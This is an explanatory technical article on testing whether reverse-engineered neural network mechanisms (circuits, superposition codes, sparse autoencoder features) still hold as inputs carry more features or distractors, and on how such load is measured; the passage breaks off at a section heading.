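# Load stress tests for reverse-engineered neural network mechanisms

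## What a load stress test is

A load stress test checks whether an explanation of how a neural network works, developed by studying easy inputs, still holds when the network has to handle more information at once. The explanation is a proposed mechanism, an account of which internal parts do what. To increase the load, the tester adds more facts to the input or includes text unrelated to the question.

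The explanations come from mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's work as reverse engineering, with the aim of completely specifying a network's computation, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode. An account that explicit yields predictions about untried inputs, and heavier inputs are an obvious place to test them.

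### Features, hidden width and interference

A network processes its input in layers. At each layer the input takes the form of a list of numbers, the activations, with one number per neuron. The length of the list is the hidden width. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that a text is in French, and researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of activations. If d features have values f₁ to f_d and directions w₁ to w_d, the activations are the weighted sum

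h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

and reading feature i back means measuring how far h extends along w_i.

A layer of width m can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data can represent more than m features by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition reduces accuracy because a readout along one direction also picks up any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it, an error called interference.

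The smallest case has two features and a single neuron. The first feature pushes the neuron to +1 and the second pushes it to −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. The readout treats a positive h as the first feature, a negative h as the second, and zero as neither. This is correct when at most one feature is on. When both are on, h is also 0, so the readout wrongly gives "absent" for both. Tests that use only inputs with one feature on would miss this failure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each feature is on independently with probability p, the code fails with probability p², and the readout recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. That share is about 0.99 at p = 0.01, 0.57 at p = 0.3, and 0 at p = 0.5.

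With three features in two dimensions, the decline is more gradual. Shi and colleagues place the directions 120 degrees apart and use a readout that replaces negative values with zero. This readout recovers a single active feature exactly. When two features have value 1, it returns one half for each. Three equally active features cancel to zero, so no readout could distinguish that input from one with no active features.

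Representational load, or load, is mainly the number of co-active features relative to the hidden width. Features are co-active when they are nonzero on the same input at the same position. Researchers can count them in these toy cases, but have to estimate their number in a trained language model because nobody has the full list of features.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

Much of the vocabulary for reverse-engineering language models developed around one small task, called indirect object identification. In this task, a model should continue a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and traced how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, solves it.

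A language model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a score called a logit. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". For GPT-2 small, it averages 3.56 on sentences of this type, and the model gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Wang and colleagues identified 26 of them. Some act at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. Others bring that information to the end of the sentence, where it directs attention away from "John". A third group copies "Mary", the name that still gets attention, to the output. As an algorithm, this amounts to collecting the names, removing any that occur twice, and outputting what remains. These 26 heads are an example of a circuit, a subset of components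 and connections that researchers claim carries out a task.

Researchers test such a claim by interfering with the network while it runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation. The crudest version sets the activation to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the average activation as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they instead used average activations over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This average preserves the sentence's grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

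Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on a second input and measures the change in the output. Wang and colleagues ran the original sentence but gave the heads that turn attention away from "John" their activations from a second sentence, in which Mary does the giving. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored "John" by about as much as it had favored "Mary". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark for interpretability methods that the apple prompt comes from, uses patching throughout. One argument for patching is that each component only takes values that it would actually produce on some input.

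A circuit also needs an overall grade. The usual one is faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. In the notation of Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the performance measure, normally the average logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. G is the full model, C is the circuit, run with all other components ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. Scores can also fall outside this range. For example, a circuit that omits components that work against the right answer can outperform the full model and score above 1.

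Wang and colleagues instead reported the difference m(G) − m(C), which was 0.46. The circuit scored 3.10 against the full model's 3.56, or 87%, and the ratio would give the same figure if the empty circuit scored zero. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the ratio and ablates by substituting average values, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines faithfulness as a distance between the two models' output probabilities, where lower is better. The score also depends on the ablation method, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed on the same circuit that Wang and colleagues studied.

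### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Heads and neurons are convenient units because the architecture defines them, but under superposition one neuron responds to several features. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to separate those features. It takes the activations of one layer, computes a coefficient for each entry in a large learned dictionary of directions, and reconstructs the activations as the sum of the entries weighted by their coefficients. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most coefficients at zero. The number of nonzero coefficients on a given token is the L0, and the part of the activations that the sum misses is the reconstruction error. The entries are only candidates for the network's features until someone tests them. When Mueller and colleagues compared methods for locating the variables that a model uses in a task,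 SAE entries did no better than plain neurons.

A transcoder uses a similar dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input. It therefore stands in for the layer's computation, whereas an SAE only redescribes a state. Researchers can replace several layers of the original network with transcoders to build a replacement model, in which they can follow a computation from one dictionary entry to the next. A transcoder's reconstruction error is the part of the layer's output that it fails to predict.

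### Why known mechanisms come from light inputs

The experiments behind these methods are small for good technical reasons. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, 100 first names, and 20 common words each for places and objects. Each of these names and words was a single token. Averaging activations position by position only works if the positions line up across sentences, which they don't in ordinary text. Patching has the same requirement, so Rai and colleagues kept each altered prompt at the token length of its original.

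Prompts with two names are convenient because they leave one right answer and one wrong answer, which is all a logit difference needs. Researchers also select prompts that the model can handle. Mueller and colleagues reasonably hold that a mechanistic analysis means little unless the model does the task well, but for a small model this requirement rules out heavier prompts. Rai and colleagues found that GPT-2 small was about 99% accurate on two-name sentences but only 60.8% accurate on sentences where Mary, John and Sam go to the store and two of them hand a drink to the third. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with roughly 65 times as many parameters, got 100% on both, so the limit was GPT-2 small's. Even so, much circuit work has kept the short prompts while moving to larger models.

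Work on how models bind one item to another shows the same pattern. To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model has to track which person loves which food. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reports that two of the main earlier studies used only two or three such pairs, and that studies that used up to seven found that the accepted mechanism predicted the model's behaviour poorly.

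The theory of superposition in toy networks focuses on light loads, where few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues used synthetic inputs because nobody knows the true features of real data, and made them sparse because superposition needs sparsity. On dense inputs, their networks stored the most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. To explain superposition, they split the training loss into separate terms for inputs with no active features, one active feature, and so on. As features get rarer, the first two terms dominate, so the analysis concentrates on inputs with a single active feature. One of their experiments packs five features into two dimensions as a regular pentagon, with each feature active 5% of the time, so two or more are active together in about 2% of inputs. The network is under load only on those inputs, and training put little pressure on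 it to handle them correctly.

The starting point of a load stress test is also uncertain, because a published circuit may already be a blend of several circuits before anyone adds load. The standard search for a circuit scores every connection on each prompt, averages the scores over the dataset and returns one circuit. Rai and colleagues point out that this procedure cannot return more than one. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that the important connections differ between templates for the same task, and that many earlier studies had averaged over templates.

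### Four ways to add load

The most direct design activates more features at once. In a toy network, the tester raises the number of nonzero inputs while keeping the weights, the hidden width and the total number of features fixed, then measures the error in reading each feature back. Fixing the weights lets the test show how a finished mechanism performs when the load increases. Elhage and colleagues instead trained a new network at every sparsity setting, which shows what a network learns under a given load. In a language model, the equivalent is to lengthen the list of pairs while keeping the form of the question the same. Gur-Arieh and colleagues went up to 20 groups of items and recorded which item the model retrieved after patching. Since a longer list also has more tokens, they ran a separate comparison to distinguish the effect of the number of groups from that of the number of tokens.

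Inserting distractors varies the irrelevant material in a prompt while keeping the question and correct answer the same. The tester measures accuracy and the logit difference, and can also check whether the proposed circuit still accounts for both. The distractors need to be chosen carefully. When Wang and colleagues put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% without it. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so extra text did no harm by itself. The second "Mary" caused the errors, because a circuit that rules out repeated names then had two names to rule out. The filler prompts of Rai and colleagues, on which GPT-2 small scores 68.4%, also mention Mary a second time. A drop in performance on such prompts combines the effect of extra content with the disruption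 of one step of the algorithm, so a tester interested in load needs the John version as well.

A tester can also raise the load by shrinking the hidden width while keeping the number of features and the frequency of each fixed. The tester then measures interference and the error in reading features back. Shi and colleagues show that interference has a minimum. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of different features, total at least d(d − m)/m. With 100 features, this minimum is 100 at width 50, 300 at width 25 and 900 at width 10. However, a narrower layer needs new training, so the mechanism may change along with the width. The layer may also hold fewer features. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, with far more features than dimensions, doubling the width doubled the number of features learned. A narrow network can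 therefore keep its interference low by dropping features, so the tester has to count how many remain. This design is hardly usable on a released language model, because a smaller model from the same family usually differs in depth as well as width.

A tester can also measure how a circuit's faithfulness changes as the density of active features or relevant items rises. The tester finds the circuit on light inputs, adds load in one of the other ways, and keeps the circuit, ablation method and performance measure fixed. They then plot faithfulness against load, recomputing both m(G) and m(∅) at each level. Any average values used for ablation should come from prompts at the same level. Even then, the ratio can mislead. If the empty circuit scores zero, a circuit that scores a constant 0.46 below the full model has a faithfulness of 0.87 when the full model scores 3.56, but only 0.63 when it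 scores 1.23. Patching gives a similar curve for a single component, showing the change in output at each level, although that change may also depend on the state of other components.

A falling curve is easier to interpret when compared with results from a second circuit. Rai and colleagues search for a new circuit on the altered prompts, then score both circuits on the same held-out examples. If both do badly, the search or the scoring method may be at fault. If the new circuit does well where the old one fails, components outside the old circuit have become important to the task.

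## Three explanations for a mechanism that fails under load

Suppose a tester has good evidence that a model answers "Who loves pie?" by working out that pie is in the second clause and then fetching the name from that clause. This account predicts the model's answers when the prompt has two clauses, but often fails when it has twenty. The model may be doing the same thing less accurately, in which case the account needs an error estimate. It may be finding the name in some other way, in which case the tester needs a new account. Or the tester's method may be giving wrong readings on the longer prompt, in which case the tester needs a better method.

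### The same mechanism with more noise

Elhage and colleagues suggest that trained networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The imagined larger network has a separate neuron for every feature, so it has no interference. The real network does the same computation with the same features, but in fewer dimensions. On this view, the aim of reverse engineering is to recover the larger network's algorithm, and a heavier input adds interference without changing that algorithm.

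The noise in a feature's reading grows with the square root of the number of active features, without a sudden jump at any load. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and its features have random directions of length 1. The reading for an absent feature should be zero, but it includes that feature's overlap with each of the k active features. These overlaps average zero and each has a variance of 1/1,000. If every active feature has the value 1, the reading is typically off by √(k/1,000), which is 0.1 for 10 active features, 0.2 for 40 and 0.4 for 160.

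Wrong answers can increase much more abruptly. If later layers treat a feature as present whenever its reading exceeds 0.5, the chance of detecting an absent feature is below one in a million with 10 active features, 0.6% with 40 and about 11% with 160. Accuracy can therefore look perfect over a long range and then drop quickly, even though the mechanism has not changed. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues learn a filter of this kind, a slightly negative bias that turns small readings into zero. A tester who records only right and wrong answers could easily mistake the sudden drop in accuracy for a change of mechanism, so the raw error in the readout is a better measure.

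Noise also affects which wrong answers appear. Interference comes from overlap, so the model should mostly confuse features whose directions are close together. If neighbouring clauses have similar directions, a model that fails to retrieve the second clause should retrieve the third far more often than the fifteenth. As load rises, its answers should spread out around the correct one.

Some of Elhage and colleagues' results complicate this explanation. The weights determine the interference, so the same combination of features produces the same error every time. Two equally active features with opposite directions, as in the one-neuron example, cancel even when no other features are active. The average error can therefore rise smoothly with load while particular combinations fail completely even at low load.

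The number of active features may also be a poor measure of load. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on groups of features that tend to occur together, the networks placed the features within each group nearly at right angles, so ten active features from one group interfere very little, while ten from different groups may interfere a lot. A researcher who studied only one group would find a clean mechanism, but a distractor that activated features from another group could make it noisy. Elhage and colleagues see some promise in studying a model on narrow ranges of input, but they want safety claims to be based on explanations that hold for all inputs.

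They also found that networks trained at different sparsity levels can arrange their features in sharply different ways. A trained network's weights stay fixed when a prompt gets longer, so this finding is consistent with the prediction that noise grows smoothly.

### A different mechanism, or a new mixture

Two mechanisms often give the same answer on light inputs, so testing on those inputs can't show which one a model uses. Asked who loves pie in "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model can get to "Ann" from the position of the clause or from the word "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional and lexical mechanisms, and they add a reflexive mechanism, in which the model holds a pointer directly to the answer. They accept that positional retrieval explains how models handle very short lists, but argue that in longer lists models combine all three mechanisms, in proportions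 that depend on where the answer is.

Rai and colleagues argue more generally that a task such as indirect object identification is a category people invented, and a model need not handle every prompt in it the same way. When they found circuits on different versions of the same task, both circuits stayed faithful on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. This is only partly evidence about load, since some versions just turned an active sentence into a passive one or replaced names with letters.

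If the mechanism changes with load, the intervention that controls the output should change too. Overwriting the model's record of the clause position would change the answer on a short list but not on a long one, where overwriting its record of the word "pie" would work instead. If the mechanism only gets noisier, overwriting the position should still work, but less precisely. To distinguish the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose prompts for which each one gives a different answer after patching. In the middle of a list of 20 groups, position alone accounted for about 20% of the model's behaviour.

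The model's accuracy may not fall at all. If lexical retrieval makes up for weak positional retrieval, the model keeps giving the right name, and a tester who looks only at its answers won't notice that the published account of how it produces them has become wrong.

A steady faithfulness score doesn't rule out a change of mechanism either. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, using an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts. The circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding, although a circuit found on either task alone explained almost none of the behaviour on the other. A circuit could likewise keep its score under load because it contains the parts for both light and heavy inputs.

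The weakness of this explanation is that a tester could attribute any loss of faithfulness to a mechanism that nobody has found yet. It needs positive evidence, such as an intervention that controls the output at high load. In 86 of Rai and colleagues' pairs, only one of the two circuits transferred, which could mean that one mechanism contains the other or that the two partly overlap, so they treat the 7 pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence. Partial overlap seems a more plausible default than a complete switch.

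### A measuring tool that fails first

A mechanism might also work exactly as described while the tester's tools stop measuring it correctly. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard patching score does not isolate the component under test, because it also includes an interaction effect, the part of the component's measured effect that depends on the state of other components.

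A load test could mislead because a component's patching score can depend on other components. Suppose the output is c × d, where the component under test supplies c and other components supply d. Patching c from 1 to 0 lowers the output by d, so the component's score is d. If extra text in the prompt halves d, the score halves too, even though the component still supplies 1. Redundancy can also hide a component altogether. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, patching one at a time changes nothing, so both score zero.

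Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that three things limit the interaction effect: how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves the activity that bypasses the component, and how nonlinear the later layers are. Load could affect all three. A second prompt that replaces twenty names will probably move more activations than one that replaces two, but adding the same distractor to both prompts may hardly change the distance between them. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect trouble under load, but it doesn't imply that every heavier prompt will cause it.

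They also regard the interaction effect as a diagnostic rather than a fault in patching, because it gives information about how components depend on one another. In the example above, the halving of d is a real change in the network, but it is a mistake to read it as a change in the component that supplies c.

*Priors in Time*, by Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), makes the corresponding argument about SAEs. Standard SAE training assumes that each token needs about the same number of dictionary entries throughout a text, but language model activations take up more dimensions as the text goes on. At some point an SAE may have too few entries to represent the activations. Its reconstruction error would then rise, and a circuit built from its entries would explain less, even if the model's answers were as good as before.

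The third prediction for a load sweep is therefore that the tool's score collapses while the model's behaviour stays the same. A change of mechanism could produce the same pattern, because a compensating mechanism would preserve the answers while the old circuit's score fell. Telling the two explanations apart requires either a second tool or an intervention that reveals the new mechanism.

Tools can also fail without their scores collapsing. Lubana and colleagues prove that if an SAE has too few entries for the local structure of the data, it can reconstruct the data accurately only by using different entries for some almost identical activations. A tester following a mechanism through those entries would see one set turn off and another turn on, which looks just like a change of mechanism. The alternative method they propose groups the tokens of a story by event, which standard SAEs mostly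 don't do, even though its reconstruction error is about the same as theirs.

### How the explanations combine

These authors are not rival groups. None of the five papers was written to explain failed load tests. Elhage and colleagues, for example, wanted to know why single neurons respond to unrelated features. Mor Geva co-authored both papers that support the argument for different mechanisms. Aaron Mueller co-authored both papers about the limits of tools and also led the patching-based MIB benchmark.

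More than one explanation can also be true at once, and the work on entity retrieval supports two of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional signal becomes more diffuse in the middle of a long list and that wrong choices cluster near the position it indicates, as the noise explanation predicts. They also found that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensate, so the mixture of mechanisms changes. The noise may be the reason for the new mixture, since a backup helps little until the main mechanism becomes unreliable.

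Tool failure probably doesn't explain the whole result. A linear classifier trained to read positions from the model's activations, without any patching, also did worse on the middle of the list as the number of groups grew. But the three mechanisms strengthen and weaken one another's effects when they indicate nearby positions, which makes an individual patching score hard to interpret.

### What separates the explanations

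A tester first has to decide what counts as load. A longer list has more items and more tokens, and may also combine features that rarely occurred together in training. Each of these could cause a different kind of failure. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists to the length of the 20-group prompts, the mixture of mechanisms still depended mainly on the number of groups. Lubana and colleagues instead varied position in the text. They estimated dimensionality across many texts at the same position, which only indirectly measures how many features are active in any one text.

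A smooth decline in accuracy as load increases is weak evidence for noise, because a mixture of mechanisms can also shift gradually. The wrong answers are better evidence. If they are spread around the right item, noise is the likely cause. If the model repeatedly picks the same distant item, the tester should look for another mechanism that selects it, or for a specific pair of features that cancel.

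To find out whether the same variables still control the output, the tester has to intervene on both the original variable and the competing ones at every level of load. Suppose the model remains accurate, but overwriting the clause position no longer changes its answer, and neither does overwriting any other variable the tester has thought of. The model may then be using a mechanism that nobody has proposed, or patching may have stopped giving useful readings. The tester cannot tell which from the intervention results alone.

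The remaining explanation is that the tools are inaccurate. One check on patching is to do it in both directions, putting activations from the altered prompt into the original run, then activations from the original prompt into the altered run. Without interaction effects, the two directions would give the same scores. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.996 between the two sets of scores when the prompts differed in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation was 0.51 for indirect object identification when the altered prompt contained three unrelated names.

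Testers can also try a tool on a network whose mechanism they already know. Such networks often come from Tracr, a program that compiles written algorithms into transformers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction effects in 99 of the 129 compiled programs they examined, so patching could pass a test on most of these and still mislead on a trained language model.

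## How load is measured inside a network

A tester can count the co-active features in a toy network, but has to estimate their number from activations in a trained language model. The available estimates measure different quantities, and some can fall while the number of co-active features rises.

### Toy networks, where the features are known

The basic measure of load is k, the number of features active on one input. Many toy experiments set p, the probability that each feature is active, so k varies randomly between inputs. With 100 independent features and p = 0.05, the average k is 5, but about 3% of inputs have ten or more active features. To plot error against load, a tester should therefore group the inputs by k.

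The load on one input is then k/m. The ratio d/m, the total number of features divided by the width, describes how crowded the layer is. A layer that holds 1,000 features in 100 dimensions has a d/m of 10 whether one feature is active or fifty.

Equal values of k/m don't always mean equal difficulty. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout that has to work for every combination of k features needs a width that grows almost as fast as k². A decoder that searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with the activations can work with a width roughly proportional to k. Doubling both k and m leaves k/m unchanged but can make the worst case harder for a linear readout, so it is safer to report both k and m.

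Feature capacity measures how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. For feature i with direction w_i, it is

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the sum covers all features, including i itself. Take two directions of length 1. If they are at right angles, the sum for either one is 1 + 0, so each capacity is 1. If they are identical, the sum is 1 + 1, so each capacity is 1/2. Three directions at 120 degrees get 2/3 each and the five directions of a regular pentagon get 2/5 each. Both arrangements therefore total 2, the number of dimensions they occupy. The total can never exceed the hidden width.

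Capacity describes the geometry of the layer and leaves out the readout. Because the formula squares the overlaps, two features get 1/2 each whether their directions are identical or opposite. The one-neuron code h = f₁ − f₂ uses opposite directions, and a suitable readout recovers both features well when they are rare. With identical directions, the activations contain only the sum of the two values, so no readout can tell which feature was on.

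Networks can also differ in ways that total capacity doesn't show. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, compared ordinary toy networks with mixtures of experts, which contain several smaller networks and send each input to only some of them. In both designs, the summed capacity roughly equaled the total width. But when they estimated features per dimension from the squared lengths of the feature directions, the estimate was higher for an ordinary network with 20 dimensions than for a mixture of four experts with 5 dimensions each.

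Capacity depends only on the weights, so it stays constant when a tester activates more features in a finished network. Packing degree, which Shi and colleagues introduce, depends on both the readout and the inputs. The tester chooses a type of decoder and a tolerance ε, then finds the largest set of overlapping features for which one decoder of that type recovers at least a share 1 − ε of each feature's variance. The packing degree is the size of that set divided by m.

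In the one-neuron code with p = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.1, the nonlinear readout that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 0.95 of each feature's variance, so the packing degree is 2. No linear readout recovers more than half, so the packing degree for linear readouts is 0. At p = 0.2, the nonlinear readout recovers only 0.75, and its packing degree also drops to 0. Packing degree therefore measures what can still be read from a layer under load, and should be plotted on the vertical axis against k or p. Because the definition requires every feature in the set to overlap with another, a layer with perfectly orthogonal features also scores 0. A tester who only wants to know how many features remain readable should drop that requirement.

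### L0 from a sparse autoencoder

The most direct stand-in for k in a language model is the L0 of an SAE, which would equal k if dictionary entries matched features one to one. However, whoever trains the SAE chooses its L0. Some designs set it directly and others control it through a penalty in the training loss (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Sparse but Wrong*). A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of coefficients on every token, so its L0 is the same for a list of two items and a list of twenty. A BatchTopK SAE picks the largest coefficients across a whole batch of tokens and switches to a fixed threshold after training. The trainer still chooses its average L0, but L0 can vary from token to token, as a load test requires.

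Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested what happens when an SAE's L0 is set wrong. They generated artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly, but with an L0 of 5 every entry mixed several correlated features. An L0 of 18 also produced mixed entries, though many entries stayed correct. Reconstruction error didn't expose the problem, because the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0 (4.88). The features in this experiment were at right angles, which is an easier case than superposition.

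Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose finding the right L0 by comparing the directions of dictionary entries. Entries that mix the same features point in similar directions, so the average absolute cosine between pairs of entries should be lowest when L0 is right, and in the toy data it was. On Google's Gemma-2-2b, the L0 selected this way also gave the best results when classifiers detected known concepts from a few entries. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. If so, a published L0 probably understates k.

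A tester can still use one fixed SAE to compare light and heavy prompts, but should report the reconstruction error alongside L0, because features missing from the dictionary add to the load without raising L0.

### Participation ratio and intrinsic dimension

Another measure needs no SAE. The tester collects activations from many inputs and computes their covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … give the variance along a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

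PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

Ten equal eigenvalues give a participation ratio of 10. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates. The ratio counts directions of variation, and a layer with m neurons has only m perpendicular directions, so the ratio cannot show that a layer holds more features than dimensions. For five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, it is at most 2.

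Researchers also use the term "intrinsic dimension", though not always for the same quantity. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes global dimension, which the participation ratio measures, from local dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data near one point. Points spread evenly around a circle have a local dimension of 1 but a participation ratio of 2.

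Chun and colleagues show that small samples make the participation ratio too low. For P inputs and Q recorded neurons, under some simplifying assumptions,

1/PR_measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR_true

Suppose the true value is 200 and Q is large enough to ignore. A sample of 100 prompts gives an estimate of about 67, and a sample of 10,000 gives about 196. A tester with many short prompts and few long ones could therefore find a drop in dimension caused entirely by the difference in sample size. The bias arises from terms in the calculation that use the same input or neuron twice, and their corrected estimator leaves those terms out.

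Noise can push the estimate the other way. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), each data point is a token's average activation over many contexts. The variation left after averaging adds about the same amount to every eigenvalue, which makes the variance look more evenly spread and raises the ratio. The variance between contexts differed by a factor of 700 across networks trained from different random seeds. The proposed correction splits the contexts into two halves and uses only the structure they share. Load tests that average this way could easily have the same problem, since a longer context may well change a token's activation more.

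### Dimension rises with position in a text

Lubana and colleagues used a version of the participation ratio to test whether activations fill more dimensions later in a text. They ran Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. For each token position, they took the activations from many passages and scaled each one to length 1. They then averaged the squared cosine over all pairs of different passages and divided 1 by that average to get the intrinsic dimension. If the activations are spread evenly over r perpendicular directions, the average squared cosine is 1/r, so the estimate is r. Leaving out each passage's comparison with itself removes the main source of small-sample bias.

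The estimated dimension rose steadily with position in both models. As a control, Lubana and colleagues shuffled the positions within each passage. This stationary surrogate contains the same activations, but every position has the same mixture of early and late tokens. Its estimated dimension stayed nearly flat, so the rise in the original data depends on position and isn't an artefact of the estimator.

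They interpret the rise to mean that more concepts are needed to explain an activation. But the passages may instead differ more in subject by the 500th token, with no more features active in any one of them.

The estimate also doesn't subtract the average activation, which could change the result a lot. Suppose half of each activation's squared length lies along one direction common to all passages, and the rest is spread evenly over 100 other directions. The estimate is then about 4. If the common share falls to a fifth, the estimate rises to about 22, even though the other 100 directions haven't changed. Repeating the measurement with the average subtracted would show how much of the rise comes from a drop in the common share.

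### Entropy-based counts of effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features by how much use they get. They add up the size of each SAE entry's coefficients over a large sample of tokens and divide by the total for all entries, which gives shares q_i that sum to 1. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

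F = exp(−Σ q_i log q_i)

Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give F of about 2.6, because entries with little activity count for less. The participation ratio gives these entries even less weight, so it is 1.9 for the same shares.

F can exceed the number of neurons. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model with activations of width 512, about 21,000 SAE entries were active at least once. Bereska and colleagues give the effective count as 5,600 in their text and 10,000 in a figure caption. The exact value is therefore uncertain, but both are far above 512.

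To validate the measure, they trained 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into 5 neurons. The counts from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with reference counts computed from the networks' weights. They also varied the SAE settings on a network with 64 hidden neurons. As the dictionary grew, the count levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak. They attribute this growth to the SAE splitting single features into several entries, and therefore recommend comparing counts only between SAEs with identical settings.

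The measure also detected the loss of features in narrower layers. Bereska and colleagues compressed a small transformer that reverses a short sequence, starting from 45 dimensions and about 12 effective features. As the width shrank towards 12, effective features per dimension rose from about 0.3 to 1. Below that width, the network lost features in step with the lost dimensions until it could no longer do the task. It never used superposition, probably because reversing a sequence keeps most features active on every input.

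### Where the measures disagree

Even without estimation errors, these measures can give opposite results. For example, a layer might have 100 features along perpendicular directions and an SAE that recovers them perfectly, so that L0 equals k. The table gives each measure's value for three large sets of inputs. On each input, all active features have the same value. The pairwise-cosine estimate is the one Lubana and colleagues used, and the participation ratio is computed after subtracting the average activation.

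| Active features on each input | L0 | Participation ratio | Pairwise-cosine estimate | Effective features F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, chosen at random | 1 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Ten, chosen at random | 10 | 99 | 55 | 100 |
| The same ten every time, at varying strength | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Going from one random active feature per input to ten raises the load tenfold. The participation ratio and F don't change, because both sets of inputs use all 100 features equally often. The pairwise-cosine estimate drops by almost half, because any two inputs now share one active feature on average, so a rise in that estimate over the course of a text is poor evidence that k has risen. Computing F from the coefficients on a single token would give a count for each input, but Bereska and colleagues validated only the pooled version.

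The result also depends on where in the prompt the tester measures. When a list of pairs grows from two to twenty, most of the new features are active at the tokens of the added pairs. L0 at the final token may hardly change, even though the attention heads that retrieve the answer have ten times as many pairs to choose from. For a retrieval mechanism, the number of pairs is the better measure of load. The tester can then use an SAE that allows L0 to vary to check whether the layer also represents more features at the position under study.

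For distractors, the same L0 comparison shows whether the filler adds active features at the position where the model answers. The participation ratio can show whether the filler makes the activations vary along more directions, as long as each condition has the same number of prompts. In a toy network, k is enough to measure load when the tester activates more features at a fixed width. When the tester shrinks the width instead, feature capacity shows how the remaining features share the space, and packing degree shows how many of them a given readout can still recover.

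When a circuit consists of SAE entries and its faithfulness is plotted against load, the number of items in the prompt is a safer measure of load than the same SAE's L0, because it doesn't depend on the SAE. An SAE that misses features on heavy prompts would lower the circuit's faithfulness score and also make L0 understate the load, so one fault would affect both axes.

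## Toy networks with more active features or fewer neurons

In a toy network, the tester chooses the features and can inspect every weight, so they don't have to guess what the network represents. If the weights stay fixed while features become active more often, the average error rises smoothly, but the arrangement of the features can change abruptly when the tester trains a new network at each level of load.

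### A network that compresses and restores its input

Most of this work uses the network that Elhage and colleagues built, or a close variant of it. The input is a list of d feature values. Each value is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list f into m activations and then tries to restore it:

h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. The network writes and reads each feature along the same direction, then adds a constant from b and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance the experimenter sets.

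Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the m most important features, where m is its number of dimensions, however sparse the inputs are. Elhage and colleagues trained the ReLU version on 20 features with 5 dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before it. On dense inputs, it also kept only the five most important features. On sparser inputs, it stored additional features, starting with less important ones, which it at first placed in pairs with opposite directions. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved much the same.

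### Phase changes

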